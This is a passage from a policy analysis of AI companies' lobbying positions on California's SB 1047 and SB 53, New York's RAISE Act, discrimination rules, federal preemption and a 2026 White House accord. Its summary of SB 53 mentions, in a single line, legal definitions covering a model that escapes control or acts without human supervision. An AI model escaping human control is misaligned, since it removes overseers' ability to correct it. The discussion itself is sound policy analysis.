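Two of Anthropic's requests concerned the list of harms. It asked legislators to remove the "vague catch-all" for comparable harms, which would have limited the bill to the named dangers. It also asked them to state that military and intelligence operations serving American national security objectives did not count as critical harms. This was close to what the ethics researcher had described to Wei and colleagues. Anthropic argued that a company should not be liable for the government's authorised use of force, and that Washington was the right place to debate military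 AI. That is a reasonable view of what a state can regulate, but the exemption would also have put the company's potential government customers outside the bill.

Legislators adopted some of these proposals in August. They dropped the state office, removed the threat of perjury charges and changed the legal standard that developers had to meet. Wiener said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes might "appease a couple of leading AI companies" but did little for academics and open-source developers.

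On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The letter is the clearest example of a company ranking AI risks for a lawmaker. Anthropic called catastrophic risks the most serious and the ones the market was least likely to handle well, and urged the state to keep a "laser focus" on them and not use the law for unrelated goals. It did not say that California should avoid other AI laws, but Amodei had given senators the same ranking. The critics' selection argument fits Anthropic better than it fits any of its competitors.

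Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. His objection resembles the ethics critics' view that what matters is how people use AI, though the veto also spared the developers who had opposed the bill from its requirements.

### The narrower law that passed

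After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a new approach. Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on their June 2025 report, and Newsom signed the bill that September. Under the law, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The cyberattack condition is narrower than the usual cyber category because it seems to leave out attacks in which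 a hacker directs the model through each step.

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying that AI would not wait for agreement in Washington. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and both had signed the letter calling the dangers theoretical. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations would drop their opposition only if legislators amended the bill further.

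Legislators had already weakened the bill to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped compulsory independent audits, and allowed companies to give the state confidential summaries of the risks of models used internally.

Much of the final text matches what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024:

- Companies decide what goes into their frameworks, and no new state office oversees them.
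- They have 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in SB 1047.
- Contractors get no whistleblower protection.
- The definition of catastrophic risk has no catch-all, and it exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

The resemblance does not show that Anthropic wrote the law, because other opponents wanted some of the same changes and the expert group had recommended an approach based on transparency. But the former congressional staffer's prediction fits well, since Anthropic already published this kind of framework and its competitors now had to. The law was lighter than Anthropic's proposal in one respect, as it omits the new liability for catastrophes that the company had called the core of its plan.

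Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the expert group's three leaders, has since agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. The appointment came after the report, so it is not evidence that the company influenced the group's advice. But it fits an interviewee's comment to Wei and colleagues that companies would seek out whoever wrote the first AI rules.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's own law on catastrophic harms, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke favourably of it but kept asking for a federal law. OpenAI could evidently accept a state law on the listed risks once it mostly required companies to publish plans and report incidents.

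### Discrimination and automated decisions

OpenAI's letter did not mention California's Assembly Bill 2930, which would have required companies that built or used automated decision tools to assess them for discrimination. Legislators weakened both this bill and SB 1047 at the same stage, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. By the end of the session, AB 2930 covered only employment, and it never reached a final vote.

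Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that examined both SB 1047 and SB 53. In May 2025 the committee held a single hearing on automated decisions and frontier models. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), a background paper for the hearing, calls the risks of automated decisions "concrete, common" and those of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. Its examples of discrimination include a health care tool that rated Black patients as lower-risk than equally sick white patients, and a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it excluded women.

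These legislators still considered discrimination despite the talk of catastrophe, but only the catastrophe bill became law. One likely reason is the number of businesses affected. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of developers, while a discrimination law would apply to thousands of employers, landlords, insurers and lenders, many of whom would object. Also, frontier companies made few of the tools in the committee's examples, most of which are simple prediction software. They may become more involved as employers begin to use general-purpose chatbots to sort job applications.

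California addressed discrimination through existing agencies, which did not need a new AI law. In 2025 its civil rights regulator adopted rules on automated systems in employment, and its privacy agency finished rules on automated decisions.

Colorado went further with a 2024 law that requires developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Many kinds of business objected, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Because the opposition was so broad, the delay is weak evidence of what frontier companies in particular wanted. The best evidence is still the papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments.

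### Overriding the states

In 2025 several companies asked the federal government to override state law. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh at Georgetown University, compares seven companies' submissions for President Trump's AI Action Plan with the plan published that July. Amazon and Google asked for federal law to replace what they called a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI asked the government to override state rules on the security of frontier models and gave SB 1047 as an example. In return, it proposed a "voluntary partnership" in which companies would deal with the federal government through a single office and federal agencies would help evaluate models.

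OpenAI wanted to replace state laws on the listed dangers it had warned about with a cooperative arrangement that it could leave. This supports the suspicion that companies prefer to discuss catastrophe without binding rules, but not the idea that OpenAI wanted such rules to protect itself from competitors.

The plan gave companies much of what they had asked for. It proposed withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI rules and speeding up permits for data centres, including a type of permit that Meta had proposed. It also included federal help in evaluating models for national security risks, which Anthropic and Amazon had asked for.

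Dinesh argues that these similarities cannot be coincidence, because agencies must consider public comments. But that duty applies to formal regulations, not to a White House plan, and an official can read a comment without being persuaded by it. Trump's government already wanted fewer rules and more data centres. The specific permit is better evidence of influence, because officials were less likely to think of it on their own. The plan also tightened the enforcement of export controls on chips, although Google, OpenAI and Meta had all asked for looser limits.

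Officials also used the plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Dinesh mentions no company request for this. Political hostility to such subjects is enough to explain the omission, as it was in Britain that February.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban. In December Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's discrimination law, which he claimed might force models to give false answers. A broad federal override threatens both state laws on catastrophic risks and those on harms such as discrimination, so a company's support for an override does not show which kind of law it dislikes more.

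### Each company's record

The table gives the positions that the companies took in their own letters, statements and submissions, or that news organisations reported.

| Company | Proposal | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support if amended | July 2024 |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 as amended | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | August 2024 |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Support | September 2025 |
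| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Oppose | August 2024 |
| OpenAI | Federal override of state rules on frontier model security | Support | 2025 |
| Google | SB 1047 | Oppose | By August 2024 |
| Google | Federal override of state AI laws | Support | 2025 |
| Meta | SB 1047 | "Significant concerns" | June 2024 |
| Microsoft | SB 1047 | None; preferred federal law | August 2024 |
| Microsoft | Voluntary, industry-led standards | Support | 2025 |
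| Amazon | Federal override of state AI laws | Support | 2025 |

Anthropic is the only company here that both promoted the list and backed a binding law on it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it used warnings of catastrophe to avoid regulation, though Anthropic may have gained an advantage over equally large rivals that published less. David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted to capture regulation at the expense of start-ups fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's heaviest duties do not apply to start-ups.

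Google comes closest to opposing both kinds of rule, since it fought SB 1047 in California and asked European governments to make rules on discrimination optional. Microsoft made the same request in Europe but avoided a public fight in California. Both records look more like a general dislike of binding rules than a plan to replace one subject with another.

Meta hardly fits the critics' account, because it mainly defended open models and has never emphasized catastrophic risk. OpenAI's position changed the most, from Altman supporting licences for advanced AI in 2023 to the company asking for a voluntary arrangement by 2025. OpenAI seems to have become less enthusiastic about regulation as bills appeared. That is consistent with its early support being partly for show, but also with a sincere preference for one federal rule over fifty state ones.

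### Political money and the 2026 accord

Lobbying totals are weaker evidence about the risk list than the letters are. Dinesh calculates from public records that Meta spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying from 2020 to mid-2025, compared with $2.6 million for OpenAI and $1.4 million for Anthropic. Most of Meta's money probably went on subjects other than AI. In 2024, Microsoft lobbied on 30 bills with AI or a related term in the title, more than any other company in the comparison, but the figures do not show whether it supported or opposed them.

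Election spending is easier to interpret because the donors have said what they want. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

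The companies are funding opposite sides of a fight over laws about catastrophic risk, which they would not be doing if they had agreed to use that risk as a shield. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated his own money, not the company's, so his donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position. But the fund he helped launch targeted the sponsor of a law about catastrophic harms.

Voluntary promises have been easier to agree on. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta signed it, though it had not signed the EU's code. A year earlier, California's legislators had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents. The companies have now accepted an outside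 auditor, but the accord is not legally enforceable.
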